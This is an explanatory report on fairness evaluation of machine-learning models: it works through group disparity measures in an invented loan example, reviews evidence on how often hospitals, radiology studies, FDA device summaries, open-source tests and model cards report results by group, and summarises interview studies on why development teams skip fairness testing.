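# Fairness evaluation in machine-learning development: why it is often skipped and how to make it part of routine testing

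## What a fairness evaluation measures and where it fits in model development

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from past examples instead of having a programmer write them. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. A fairness evaluation measures whether a model's errors or decisions differ between groups of people. It might show that a lender's model turns down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability for which the law or the developer's own policy forbids unjustified differences.

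### How teams build a model and what they test

Descriptions of model development mostly follow the same order. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) begins with the problem the system should solve and whether AI improves on what the organisation already does. The team next translates that need into technical choices. For example, a lender that wants "good borrowers" has to choose something a computer can predict, such as whether an applicant will repay in full. The team then collects and cleans data, trains a model, tests whether it works well enough to deploy, deploys it, and monitors it for any decline in performance.

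To test a model, the team keeps part of its data, called the test set, out of training. It then runs the trained model on the test set and compares the outputs with the known answers. The model's accuracy is the share of test cases it gets right.

Practitioners name accuracy most often when asked what they test. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people in government, research and industry which properties they usually test, or should test. Accuracy and closely related measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, far more than any other property. Bias made up about 6%, the same as response time, and fairness appeared in two answers. The sample is small, and people could answer with what they think they should test, so the survey may well overstate how often anyone checks for bias. Test code also concentrates on a few properties.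 *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) found that developers in 11 open-source projects tested 17 properties but only 20% to 30% of them often, including consistency, correctness and efficiency.

Developers check more than accuracy when they turn a model into a product. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about moving a model from a notebook (an interactive document that mixes code, charts and comments) to a running product. The practitioners described automatic checks on data quality, tests with mock data, tests for drift (a change in the incoming data since training) and A/B tests, which compare versions of a system on live users. Fairness is not among the 23 engineering changes or 20 quality attributes listed in the paper, but the interviews covered engineering in general and had no section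 on fairness.

Shome and colleagues also observe, without applying the point to fairness, that a data scientist working in a notebook sees the charts and tables and notices when something looks odd. Nobody watches an automated system this way, so the team has to build substitutes for that person. A comparison between groups that someone ran once in a notebook therefore seems unlikely to do much for the next version of the model unless the team also adds it to the automated tests.

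### A loan model, group by group

Suppose a lender has trained a model to approve or refuse loan applications and tests it on 10,000 applicants, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. In this invented example, the lender knows which applicants would repay, including those the model refuses. Real lending records do not show whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
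|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Would repay | 4,800 | 1,000 | 5,800 |
| Would not repay | 3,200 | 1,000 | 4,200 |
| Approved, would repay | 4,320 | 750 | 5,070 |
| Approved, would not repay | 640 | 150 | 790 |
| **Base rate** | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| **Selection rate** | 62% | 45% | 58.6% |
| **True-positive rate** | 90% | 75% | 87.4% |
| **False-positive rate** | 20% | 15% | 18.8% |
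| **Precision** | 87.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% |
| **Accuracy** | 86% | 80% | 84.8% |

All the percentages come from the counts above them, and group B will do to show how.

- The base rate is the share of the group that merits the favourable decision, which here means the share that would repay: 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%. It describes the applicants, and no change to the model alters it.
- The selection rate is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. The model approves 750 repayers and 150 non-repayers, so 900 of 2,000, or 45%.
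- The true-positive rate is the share of people who merit the favourable decision and receive it: 750 of the 1,000 who would repay, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who do not merit the decision but receive it anyway: 150 of the 1,000 who would not repay, or 15%.
- Precision starts from the approvals. Of the 900 people in group B who get a loan, 750 would repay it, which is 83.3%.

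Accuracy counts both correct approvals and correct refusals. In group B, the model correctly approves 750 people and correctly refuses 850, so 1,600 of its 2,000 decisions are correct.

A lender that looked only at the last column would see 84.8% accuracy and might be satisfied. That figure is an average weighted by group size, and group A supplies 80% of the applicants (0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 80%). The smaller a group is, the less its results affect the total.

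The six-point accuracy gap also understates the difference in how the model treats creditworthy people. The model refuses one in ten applicants who would repay in group A and one in four in group B. As a result, 250 people in group B are refused loans they would have repaid, compared with 100 if group A's rate applied. Accuracy hides part of this difference because it combines wrongful refusals with wrongful approvals. The model wrongly approves a smaller share of non-repayers in group B (15% against 20%), which partly offsets the wrongful refusals in the total.

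Such a gap is called a disparity. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, describes how to state it as a difference or as a ratio. The selection rates differ by 17 percentage points, and their ratio is 45 divided by 62, or about 0.73. The true-positive rates differ by 15 points, and their ratio is about 0.83. Deciding which measure should count is harder, because some fairness measures conflict with one another.

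### Disaggregated evaluation and its place in the process

Disaggregated evaluation reports a performance measure separately for each group, as the first two columns of the table do. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example of why this matters. A test set has 90 cases from one group and 10 from another. The system gets every case from the larger group right and every case from the smaller group wrong, but its overall accuracy is still 90%.

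The practice is older in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration has required since 1998 that companies break down clinical trial results by groups such as age, race and gender. In AI the best-known example is the Gender Shades study, which examined three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. As Barocas and colleagues recount, the programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Reporting only by gender or only by skin tone would have understated the problem, which is the argument for also reporting on combinations of groups.

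Outsiders such as journalists and university researchers ran many of the well-known evaluations of this type on products already in use. Barocas and colleagues point out that a development team can run the same kind of evaluation before deployment to decide whether its system is ready. The team is in some ways better placed to do this because it knows how the parts of the system fit together, while outsiders can usually only feed in inputs and observe the outputs.

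The fairness calculation fits best in the testing step, where the team already has the test set, the model's outputs and the correct answers. It also needs a record of which group each person belongs to, and with that record the computation is trivial. The preparation has to come earlier. Somebody has to decide at the requirements step which groups and which errors matter, and somebody has to make sure at the data step that the test set contains enough people from each group, with their membership recorded. Researchers have paid much less attention to the requirements step. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) classifies 95 studies, of which 31 concern model development, 34 concern monitoring and retraining, and only 6 concern the definition of the problem.

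The results also depend on which part of the system the team evaluates. A face-identification program must first detect that a face is present, so an evaluation that uses only successfully detected faces will miss every detection failure. Likewise, if loan officers can overrule the model, the table above describes only the model's recommendations, and the lender's actual decisions may look better or worse.

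Teams need to keep measuring fairness after release, because applicants change and models are retrained. The main voluntary guidance in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), calls for tests before deployment and regularly in operation, and lists fairness and bias alongside validity, safety, security and privacy. NIST is revising the framework, and a July 2025 White House plan directed it to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, so the wording may change.

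### Lost opportunities and poorer service

In the loan example, people are harmed by being denied an opportunity. Fairlearn calls this an allocation harm and lists hiring, school admissions and lending as typical settings. It uses the term quality-of-service harm for cases where a system works less well for some people, even if it doesn't grant or deny them anything. For example, Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which five commercial speech recognition systems had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers.

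What a team should measure depends on whether the harm is one of allocation or service. For a loan model, the selection rate and the true-positive rate describe who gets the money. A dictation program makes no favourable decision, so it has no selection rate, and it makes more sense to compare the share of words it gets wrong for each group. One system can also cause both harms. If an employer used the same speech recogniser to transcribe and score job interviews, applicants could lose jobs because of its poorer transcripts. Fairlearn also lists stereotyping and erasure (behaving as if a group did not exist) as harms, but allocation and service are the easiest to measure, and most of the methods deal with them.

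### When an evaluation becomes a test

The loan table is a fairness evaluation. It shows the size of the disparities, but not whether the model is acceptable. A fairness test adds a condition for passing or failing. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a fairness bug as an imperfection in a software system that causes a mismatch between the required fairness conditions and the existing ones, and fairness testing as any activity that runs the code to reveal such bugs. Under these definitions, a disparity can be a bug only if there is a required condition that it violates.

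Suppose the lender had decided in advance that true-positive rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points. The model would fail because its gap is 15 points, but it would pass if the limit were 20. The limit is a policy choice, and a team that picks it after seeing the results can set one that almost any model would meet. In the Playbook that accompanies its framework, NIST advises organisations to define the acceptable level of difference and the action to take if a disparity exceeds it.

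A fairness evaluation also requires many outputs, whereas a programmer can usually run an ordinary software test by checking one output against one expected answer. In the loan example, the lender can detect the 15-point gap only by comparing many applicants from both groups.

A model can fail such a test without being unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when groups differ, even a model that predicts as well as the available information allows will not, in general, perform equally well for all of them. In the loan example, 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, so some gap in the true-positive rate could appear even with the best possible predictions. Equal figures can also mislead if the test data systematically leave out part of the population, because they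 may not hold for the people who will actually apply. Pfohl and colleagues still regard disaggregated evaluation as critical, and advise supplementing it with explicit assumptions about where the differences come from. On that view, a 15-point gap is a good reason to hold the loan model back and look for the cause.

### Model cards

The proposal that developers routinely report results by group dates from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The paper observed that machine learning had no standard way to document how a model performs, and that systematic errors had come to light only after models were in use. It proposed that every released model come with a model card, a one- to two-page document that states what the model is for and which uses are out of scope, describes the data, explains the choice of measures, and gives results for individual groups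 and combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible.

Their worked example was a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When they broke down the results by age and gender, they found that the program missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's. It was also much more often wrong when it labeled an older man as smiling, which means its precision, as used in the loan table, was lower for that group. A second card covered a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the fifth performed far more evenly across the different terms. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that each new release needs a new card.

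"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a model card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. The paper's proposal does not require anyone to publish a card or fill in the results for each group.

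## How often models are tested for group disparities before use

Estimates of how often organisations check for group disparities range from about three in four, among US hospitals that use predictive models, to fewer than one in ten, among public summaries of AI medical devices. They differ mainly because researchers counted different things. Some asked organisations what they do, while others checked whether published studies, regulatory filings, test code or model cards included results by group. None examined the pre-release test records of a sample of models, which a direct answer would require.

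### What US hospitals report

The best survey figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly questionnaire on information technology. The association sends it to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that whoever knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer, complete it. In 2024, 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals (51%) responded. ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, funds the survey and published the 2023 and 2024 results in September 2025 as *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*.

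In 2024, 71% of hospitals had a predictive model built into their electronic health record, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. The evaluation figures cover only hospitals with such a model (1,696 in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024). These hospitals reported what share of their models had been evaluated on data from the hospital or its health system.

| | All or most models | Some or few models | Total | Don't know |
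|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% | not given |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% | 21% |
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | 80% | not given |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 82% | 15% |

The share of hospitals that evaluated any of their models for bias barely changed between the two years, but the share that evaluated all or most of them rose by 13 points. It seems that hospitals already checking some models began to check more, and that few hospitals started checking for the first time. This is partly a guess, because the two rounds did not have exactly the same respondents. In both years, more hospitals evaluated models for accuracy than for bias.

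In the survey, 74% of hospitals said they evaluated at least a few of their models for bias and 21% did not know, which leaves only about 5% that said they evaluated none. The "don't know" group is much larger and hard to classify. In 2024, 66% of hospitals named a dedicated committee or task force as accountable for evaluating models and only 41% named IT staff, so a chief information officer who answers the survey will often be describing other people's work. Some of the 21% may well have evaluated models for bias without the respondent knowing. But if the person who knows most about the hospital's IT had not heard of an evaluation, it probably did not delay the release of any model.

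The question's example of a bias evaluation is "false positive parity across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors", so a hospital could count a comparison of patients with and without diabetes. Hospitals did not say which groups they compared, how large the differences were or whether a bad result ever stopped a model. The question also doesn't specify when the evaluation had to take place, so a hospital that started using a model in January and first compared its errors by race in June would give the same answer as one that compared them before using the model.

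The 57% figure also leaves out most tests by the companies that sell the models. In 2024, 80% of these hospitals used models from the vendor of their record system. A vendor's comparison of error rates between groups before sale would count only if it used the hospital's own data. Asking about local data makes sense because a model can perform differently on a different population. But the 57% describes what hospitals do after they receive a model, and some of the models in the other 43% may have been tested for bias elsewhere.

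In 2024, 62% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 31% of independent hospitals reported evaluating models for bias, apparently meaning all or most of their models. A year earlier the shares were 46% and 30%, so nearly all of the improvement was in multi-hospital systems. For-profit hospitals reported the highest rate of any category, 83%. The same share reported evaluating accuracy, and in 2023 both rates were 85%. The rates may match because a few chains gave one answer for all their hospitals, in which case the 83% reflects fewer separate decisions than the number of hospitals suggests.

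Non-response probably makes evaluation look more common nationally than it is. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared hospitals that answered the survey with those that did not. The non-respondents were more often small, rural and independent, and hospitals of these types report less evaluation. Analysts correct for this by giving more weight to the hospitals of these types that did answer. The correction works only if those hospitals resemble the non-respondents in other respects, but a hospital where nobody deals with AI may be less likely to return a questionnaire about it.

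### Opposite headlines from the same survey

Two trade press articles used the hospital association's survey to reach opposite conclusions about whether most hospitals check their predictive AI for bias. Healthcare Dive reported that most do, based on the 74% figure from 2024. eMarketer's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias* used the 44% figure from 2023, which Nong and colleagues had published in *Health Affairs*.

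The difference in year hardly matters, because the 2023 answers alone could support either headline. That year, 73% of hospitals evaluated at least a few models and 44% evaluated all or most. A hospital that checked one of its ten models would count toward the 73% but not the 44%.

Analysts also use different samples of hospitals. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, put the share that evaluated most or all models for bias in 2024 at 52.9%, about four points below the official figure. Their sample of 1,752 hospitals included those whose models are not connected to the health record, which they suspect have invested less in using models routinely. Huang and colleagues used a sample closer to the official one and found 45% for 2023 and 56.9% for 2024. Multiplying 71% by 57% gives a share of about 40% for all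 US hospitals, including those without any predictive model.

Other papers that cite the survey tend to leave out these details. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the 44% as a share of 2,425 hospitals that use predictive models, but the 2,425 are all the hospitals that answered the question about use, including those that have no models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* states that 56.9% of hospitals conducted bias assessments and omits the words "all or most". A reader would conclude that the other 43% do nothing, although many of them evaluate some models or do not know.

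The 2025 round has not updated the evaluation figures. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals and reported which kinds of AI they use and who developed them, but no evaluation rates. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI by 2025, mostly to draft notes from recorded consultations. The evaluation questions in 2023 and 2024 were about predictive models only, so the older figures cover less and less of the AI that hospitals use. In its latest questionnaire, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks about the evaluation of predictive and generative AI separately. It also asks hospitals what share of their AI tools they have development and testing information for, which may give some indication of how much they learn from vendors.

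### Published studies of radiology products

Researchers publish many studies of how well commercial radiology software works, which allows a different kind of count. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, searched the medical database PubMed and a register of products certified for sale in Europe. They found 545 studies published since 2010 that tested one or more of 252 products on an external group of patients.

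The researchers stated how many patients belonged to each group by sex, age or race in 392 of the studies. They reported how well the product worked for each group in only 83. Six of the 83 lacked the patient numbers, so 77 studies (14%) included both. Readers need both, because they can learn little from a group's result without knowing whether it comes from 10 patients or 1,000. The 77 studies cover 52 products, and the other 200 products have no study with both.

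| | Studies where the comparison applies | Patient numbers by group | Patient numbers and performance by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 453 | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 545 | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 545 | 45 | 8 |

The first row leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the breast and prostate, where comparing the sexes makes no sense. Researchers record sex more readily than any other attribute, yet only about one study in eight compares performance by sex. Eight studies in the whole collection compare it by race or ethnicity.

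Walston and colleagues also worked out how much an overall figure can hide. Suppose a product has an overall sensitivity *S*, which is the medical name for the true-positive rate, and a group makes up a share *x* of the patients. In the worst case all of the product's misses fall in that group, and the group's sensitivity is then

1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

or zero if the result is negative. One chest X-ray product averaged a sensitivity of 84% across its studies, and women made up 47% of the patients. The sensitivity for women could therefore have been as low as 66% without changing the average. Asian patients typically made up about 14% of the datasets that recorded race, and for a group of that size the lower limit is zero.

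Strictly, *x* should be the group's share of the patients who have the disease, since only they can be missed. In the loan example, the equivalent is group B's share of the applicants who would repay, which is 1,000 of 5,800, or 17.2%. The model's overall true-positive rate is 87.4%. If all 730 wrongful refusals fell on group B, its true-positive rate would be 27%. The actual rate is 75%, but a lender who saw only the overall figure could not rule out any rate between 27% and 100%.

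Reporting has not clearly improved with time. The odds that a study reported performance by group rose by about 4% with each later year of publication, but the confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. The review also found no detectable difference between studies funded by the manufacturer and other studies, but the confidence interval included both half and nearly double the odds, so sponsored studies could be better or worse. Results by group appeared in 30% of chest X-ray studies and 8% of MRI studies, and no specialty or type of scan exceeded 30%.

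These figures count publications, which are a poor guide to when testing took place. Some of the studies date from before the product had a name, while others come from hospitals that tested a product already on the market. Walston and colleagues also excluded company white papers and conference abstracts, and regulators do not require manufacturers to publish the evidence behind an application. A company could therefore have compared its product's error rates by sex and race before launch without the results appearing in any of the 545 studies.

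### Summaries of authorised medical devices

Regulatory filings give more direct evidence of what happens before use, because a manufacturer needs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device before selling it. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each decision. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the summaries for 691 AI devices the agency cleared between 1995 and July 2023, more than three quarters of them in radiology.

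Sixty of the 691 devices (8.7%) had performance reported separately by group. Of those 60, 49 had results by sex (about 7% of all devices), 37 by age, and 17 by race or ethnicity (about 2.5% of all devices). One summary gave results by skin tone.

The low figure for group results reflects a general lack of detail about performance in the summaries, as well as a particular neglect of fairness. Only 24% gave a sensitivity, and more than half did not state how many people or scans the manufacturer had used in testing. A summary without an overall sensitivity is unlikely to give one for women.

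Unlike the radiology studies, the summaries included group results more often over time. They appeared for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 on, a difference far too large to be due to chance. It is unclear why the journals show no similar trend, since both collections consist largely of radiology products. One possible explanation is that manufacturers write the summaries and mostly other people write the papers, so manufacturers may have changed what they submit without affecting what hospital researchers publish. About four in five of the newer summaries still had no results by group.

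Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, covered the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024, but checked instead whether each device's summary described the people in the test data. The summaries gave sex for 73 devices (43.5%) and race or ethnicity for 26 (15.5%). The paper's abstract states that 15.5% "provided demographic data", but that figure covers race or ethnicity alone. With sex included, the share is 45.8%.

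These percentages are not comparable with the 8.7%, and they don't show that testing by group became much more common. They count descriptions of the test data, which, like the first row of the loan table, give the size of each group but not how the model treats it. In the radiology review, 392 studies described the patients, and 77 of those also gave results for each group. Almarie and colleagues did not count performance by group, so their figures cannot show whether the increase from 2021 continued.

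A public summary is also much shorter than the application behind it, so it may leave out a comparison that the manufacturer did and that the FDA may have seen. The counts do show that a hospital could rarely learn from the FDA's public summary, before buying a device, how well the device works for each group of patients.

### Tests in open-source projects

Test code is in some ways better evidence than a survey answer, because anyone can read what it checks. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, the main study of test code cited here, found that fairness was among the least tested properties. It took the 500 most popular of 29,972 GitHub projects and narrowed them to 11 that contained a trained model and had tests in Python or C/C++. It then sorted a sample of each project's tests by the property they checked.

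Seven of the 11 projects had tests under the heading "bias and fairness". They made up 6.3% of the sampled tests in DeepChem, a library for drug discovery and chemistry, which was the highest share. The lowest was 0.3% in Magenta, which generates music and art. Apollo, a self-driving system, had 0.5%.

The researchers found the most fairness testing in a chemistry library, which predicts such things as how well a molecule dissolves, because they counted tests involving other meanings of "bias". They included tests for overfitting (when a model learns its training examples too closely to work on new ones) and underfitting because these concern "inductive bias", the assumptions a learning method makes in order to generalise. They also counted tests that switch a network's "bias parameter" on and off, but this parameter is a constant added inside a calculation and has nothing to do with groups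 of people. NanoDet, which detects objects in images, came second with 5.9%, and the example given for it concerns how the program assigns labels during training.

None of the tests that the paper describes in detail compares results for two groups of people. The true share of tests that do so could therefore be close to zero in all 11 projects. This is not a serious failing for several of them, because their data, such as molecules, have no protected attributes. It matters more for the two speech systems in the sample, because speech recognisers are known to make more errors for some groups of speakers. Yet only 1.2% of DeepSpeech's tests came under the fairness heading, and none of the tests for the voice assistant Mycroft did.

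Eleven projects are too few to estimate a rate for the industry, and popular open-source software differs from the private code of a bank or an insurer. Open-source maintainers may also leave the evaluation to whoever trains and deploys a model with their software. The code is now several years old. More recent work with practitioners, such as the survey by Lewis and colleagues, has similar findings but relies on what people say rather than on their code.

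### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main public website for sharing trained models, and its developers can attach a model card to each one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the site as of October 2022 and found that 32,111 of 74,970 models, or about 43%, had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most models without cards had few users.

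A program searched the cards for standard sections and found one on training in 74.3% of them, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. Only 26.9% of all the evaluation sections contained performance results that the analysis could recognise, so roughly 4% of all cards had them. Liang and colleagues remark that these results tended to be figures for the whole test set. They do not count the cards with results by group, but the number must have been small. Some developers may have put results under another heading, where this method would have missed them.

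*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from the same site, chosen from a range of model types, and found that about 60% addressed bias and fairness, counting any mention of the subject. The earlier study, which found 17%, covered every card on the site and looked for a section on limitations in general, so the two figures are not evidence of a rise.

They also graded each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The cards often mentioned bias and fairness but rarely described them in depth, whereas more than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation measures, usually in detail. A typical passing mention might warn that the model could reproduce biases in its training data. A developer can write that warning without running any test, but Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards to report results for each group.

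Many models on the site are also general-purpose components. Someone who adapts a language model to screen complaints or rank applicants would have to test the finished system, and the results would not usually appear on the original model's card. The largest language-model developers often publish information about bias in long technical reports instead of on model cards.

### Errors in both directions

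Counts based on public documents probably understate how often models are tested for group disparities, because developers can compare groups without publishing the results. The 52 radiology products with complete group results are therefore best read as a minimum. Someone tested each of them, though not necessarily before a hospital used it, and nobody knows how many of the other 200 were tested privately.

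The hospital survey, by contrast, probably overstates how often models are tested thoroughly. Respondents describe their own organisation, the acceptable answer is fairly obvious, and one quick comparison of two groups is enough to count a model as evaluated. Reports of bias on model cards have the same weakness, and the open-source study's loose definition of fairness inflated its count.

The low and high figures count different things (products, hospitals, and sections of a document), so the true rate does not necessarily lie between them. A hospital might have carefully evaluated a radiology product on local patients even though the product has no published results by group. An independent hospital might also be using a product with a good published study without ever having checked it. To find out how common each situation is, researchers would have to follow the same models from the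 developer's tests through to the hospital's, and none of these studies did.

Companies have more reason to publish a test that finds equal performance across groups than one that finds a large gap. If they often withhold unfavorable results, the published results would make disparities look smaller than they are and testing look rarer than it is.

The more consistent finding is that evaluations often stop short of measuring group disparities. More hospitals evaluate models for accuracy than for bias, many more radiology studies describe their patients than report results for each group, and model cards mention bias more often than they include measurements of it. These comparisons are more reliable than the percentages themselves because, in each one, the same researchers used the same method for both figures.

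### Sectors outside these counts

The rates for models that affect decisions about individuals all come from health care, not from lending, hiring, insurance, education, housing, policing or public benefits. Some employers have published audits of hiring tools, mainly where a law requires it, but these audits do not show how many employers never did one. The open-source and model-card studies cover many uses but do not separate out systems used to make decisions about people.

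Even within health care, the data have considerable gaps. The hospital survey leaves out doctors' practices, insurers, and federal hospitals, such as those for veterans, and the evaluation figures don't cover generative AI.

Banks and employers cannot safely treat the hospital figures as a norm either. A hospital that predicts sepsis can later see which patients developed it, although treatment may change the outcome for some of them. A lender cannot see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can compare approval rates between groups fairly easily but has much more difficulty comparing true-positive rates. A regulator also examines evidence for some of the medical devices before they are sold, while most loan and hiring models undergo no equivalent review.

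## Why development teams leave fairness testing out

Most of the evidence on why teams skip fairness tests comes from asking the people who build the models. Few of them object to fairness. More often they say nobody asked for a fairness test, so the team spent its time on work that was requested. The likely causes are no written requirement, no owner, deadlines, lack of training, and fear of creating a record of a problem. The evidence is best for the missing requirement and very thin for the fear of a record.

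### What practitioners do instead

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build or manage AI systems on projects in 23 countries. The interviewees worked in fields such as banking, health care, telecommunications and computer vision, mostly in teams of 4 to 12. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and personal contacts and did not mention fairness in the invitation, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

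| Question | Answer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which measures does the team use to check fairness? | Explicit fairness measures | 3 |
| | Little or no fairness evaluation | 12 |
| | Ordinary accuracy measures as a stand-in | 11 |
| How does it weigh fairness against performance, usability and deadlines? | Fairness plays no part in the decision | 16 |
| | Fairness is negotiable | 6 |
| | Fairness is a core value | 4 |
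| How does it weigh fairness against adding features? | Features come first | 16 |
| | Fairness comes first or equal | 5 |
| | The team neglects fairness entirely | 3 |
| | It depends on the feature | 2 |

The explicit measures included statistical parity, which compares selection rates between groups. The stand-ins included accuracy and precision. These can reveal a disparity if the team computes them separately for each group, but can hide it if the team computes them for everyone together, as overall accuracy did in the loan example. The answers mostly just name the measures, so it is unclear which way the teams computed them.

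The categories can overlap because the researchers sorted quotations, and one person could supply several. On the first question, two participants each appear in two groups. The three counts still add up to 26, so at least two other people must be in no group. Another table in the same paper divides the answers into 2, 8 and 16. The difference between 11 and 12 is therefore not meaningful, but both tables show that only two or three people used explicit fairness measures.

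The result of 16 out of 26 also can't be generalized to 62% of the industry, because the participants were volunteers and the sample included no large companies with their own responsible-AI teams. Some participants did not know what fairness meant in this context until the interviewer explained it, which may have shaped their later answers. People also tend to present themselves well on a subject like this, so the actual situation could be worse than they reported.

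*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) describes similar habits at a single employer, a South American software company with 1,200 employees. It draws on interviews with 22 staff from four projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for the energy sector, an educational use of language models, and facial recognition. Staff looked for bias by, for example, trying the systems on people with different skin tones and altering images to see how the model's output changed. But they mostly improvised these checks for each project, and the measures they named were again accuracy, recall (another name for the true-positive rate) and precision. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent.

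### What has persisted since 2019

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), the first large study of the subject, drew on interviews with 35 practitioners at 10 major companies and a survey of 267 people across the industry. In the survey, 36% said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and 21% said it did so "a lot" or "a great deal". The researchers asked only 26% of respondents, about 69 people, about automated fairness tests. Of those, 20% (about 14 people) said it was at least very accurate that their team ran such tests.

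Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). Fairness work at these companies usually depended on a few committed individuals, and teams often found problems by chance. Boufaied and colleagues also cite several studies, including a 2021 interview study by Rakova and colleagues, that found organisations treated fairness as optional or as something to address when time allowed.

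The informal checks, the lack of fairness measures and the pressure to ship all reappear in the 2025 interviews. Software for measuring disparities has become much easier to get since the early studies, and one of the 26 practitioners interviewed described using Fairlearn, so a lack of software cannot be the whole explanation. The early studies drew mainly on technology companies, many of them large, whereas the 26 practitioners mostly worked in small teams, and nobody went back to the same companies. The studies therefore show that the problem still exists in 2025, but not whether the large companies have improved.

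### No written requirement

A data science manager told Boufaied and colleagues that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized". A developer said their team had no trade-off to make because it had no fairness requirement. Ten of the 26 participants said their organisation did not formally document fairness requirements, and one of them explained that everything went through internal meetings.

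A requirement puts a task in the plan, so somebody will notice if it is missing. It also gives testers something to test against. Without a stated limit, they would have no basis for deciding whether the lender's 15-point gap in true-positive rates was a failure.

Good intentions do not seem to be enough to keep fairness testing in place when it isn't an official process. A practitioner who worked with Madaio and colleagues said that even in a room full of people who care, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". Another recalled that once their company had a checklist for accessibility for disabled users, it no longer mattered if only one person asked for a review. Teams did not hold back releases over accessibility problems at first, but later they did.

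This is the best supported of the five causes, because practitioners at different kinds of company gave the same explanation five years apart. But the evidence is self-reported, and none of these studies compared similar teams with and without a requirement. Companies that write down a requirement probably already care more about fairness, so the same document might achieve less in an indifferent company. Some participants in the checklist study also expected teams to game any item that asked for a fixed number of things, or to tick boxes without discussing the problem.

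### No clear owner

If nobody is assigned to test for fairness, the task falls to whoever is willing to raise the issue. One participant in the checklist study described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no set point for raising concerns. Others wanted to push harder but worried about their careers, and one remarked that senior staff find it easy to tell junior designers to do the ethical thing. Most of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed said their organisations did not generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it on their own time.

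De Souza Santos and colleagues first interviewed professional testers at the South American company, but found that data scientists and programmers were doing most of the fairness checks. Testers mainly helped to define scenarios. The people who built a model therefore also decided how to check it, with little help from colleagues trained to find faults. The researchers suggest dedicated roles or teams that combine several specialties.

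Somebody at that company was doing the checks, so its case does not prove that fairness has no owner. Good evidence shows that fairness work often depends on volunteers or on the model's own developers, but the evidence on whether naming an owner would lead to more tests is weaker. A named owner with no time and no authority to delay a release could end up as one more person raising complaints.

### Deadlines and incentives

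Most of these interviews include complaints about time. "I get paid to go fast," one engineer told Madaio and colleagues, adding that competitors released something every week. A coworker in product management found it hard to justify fairness work because it did not affect any of the metrics the company used to judge the team. Staff at the South American company said that pressure for quick results had kept them from investigating bias in depth. One of the 26 practitioners would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness issues remained. Only a few said they would extend the deadline.

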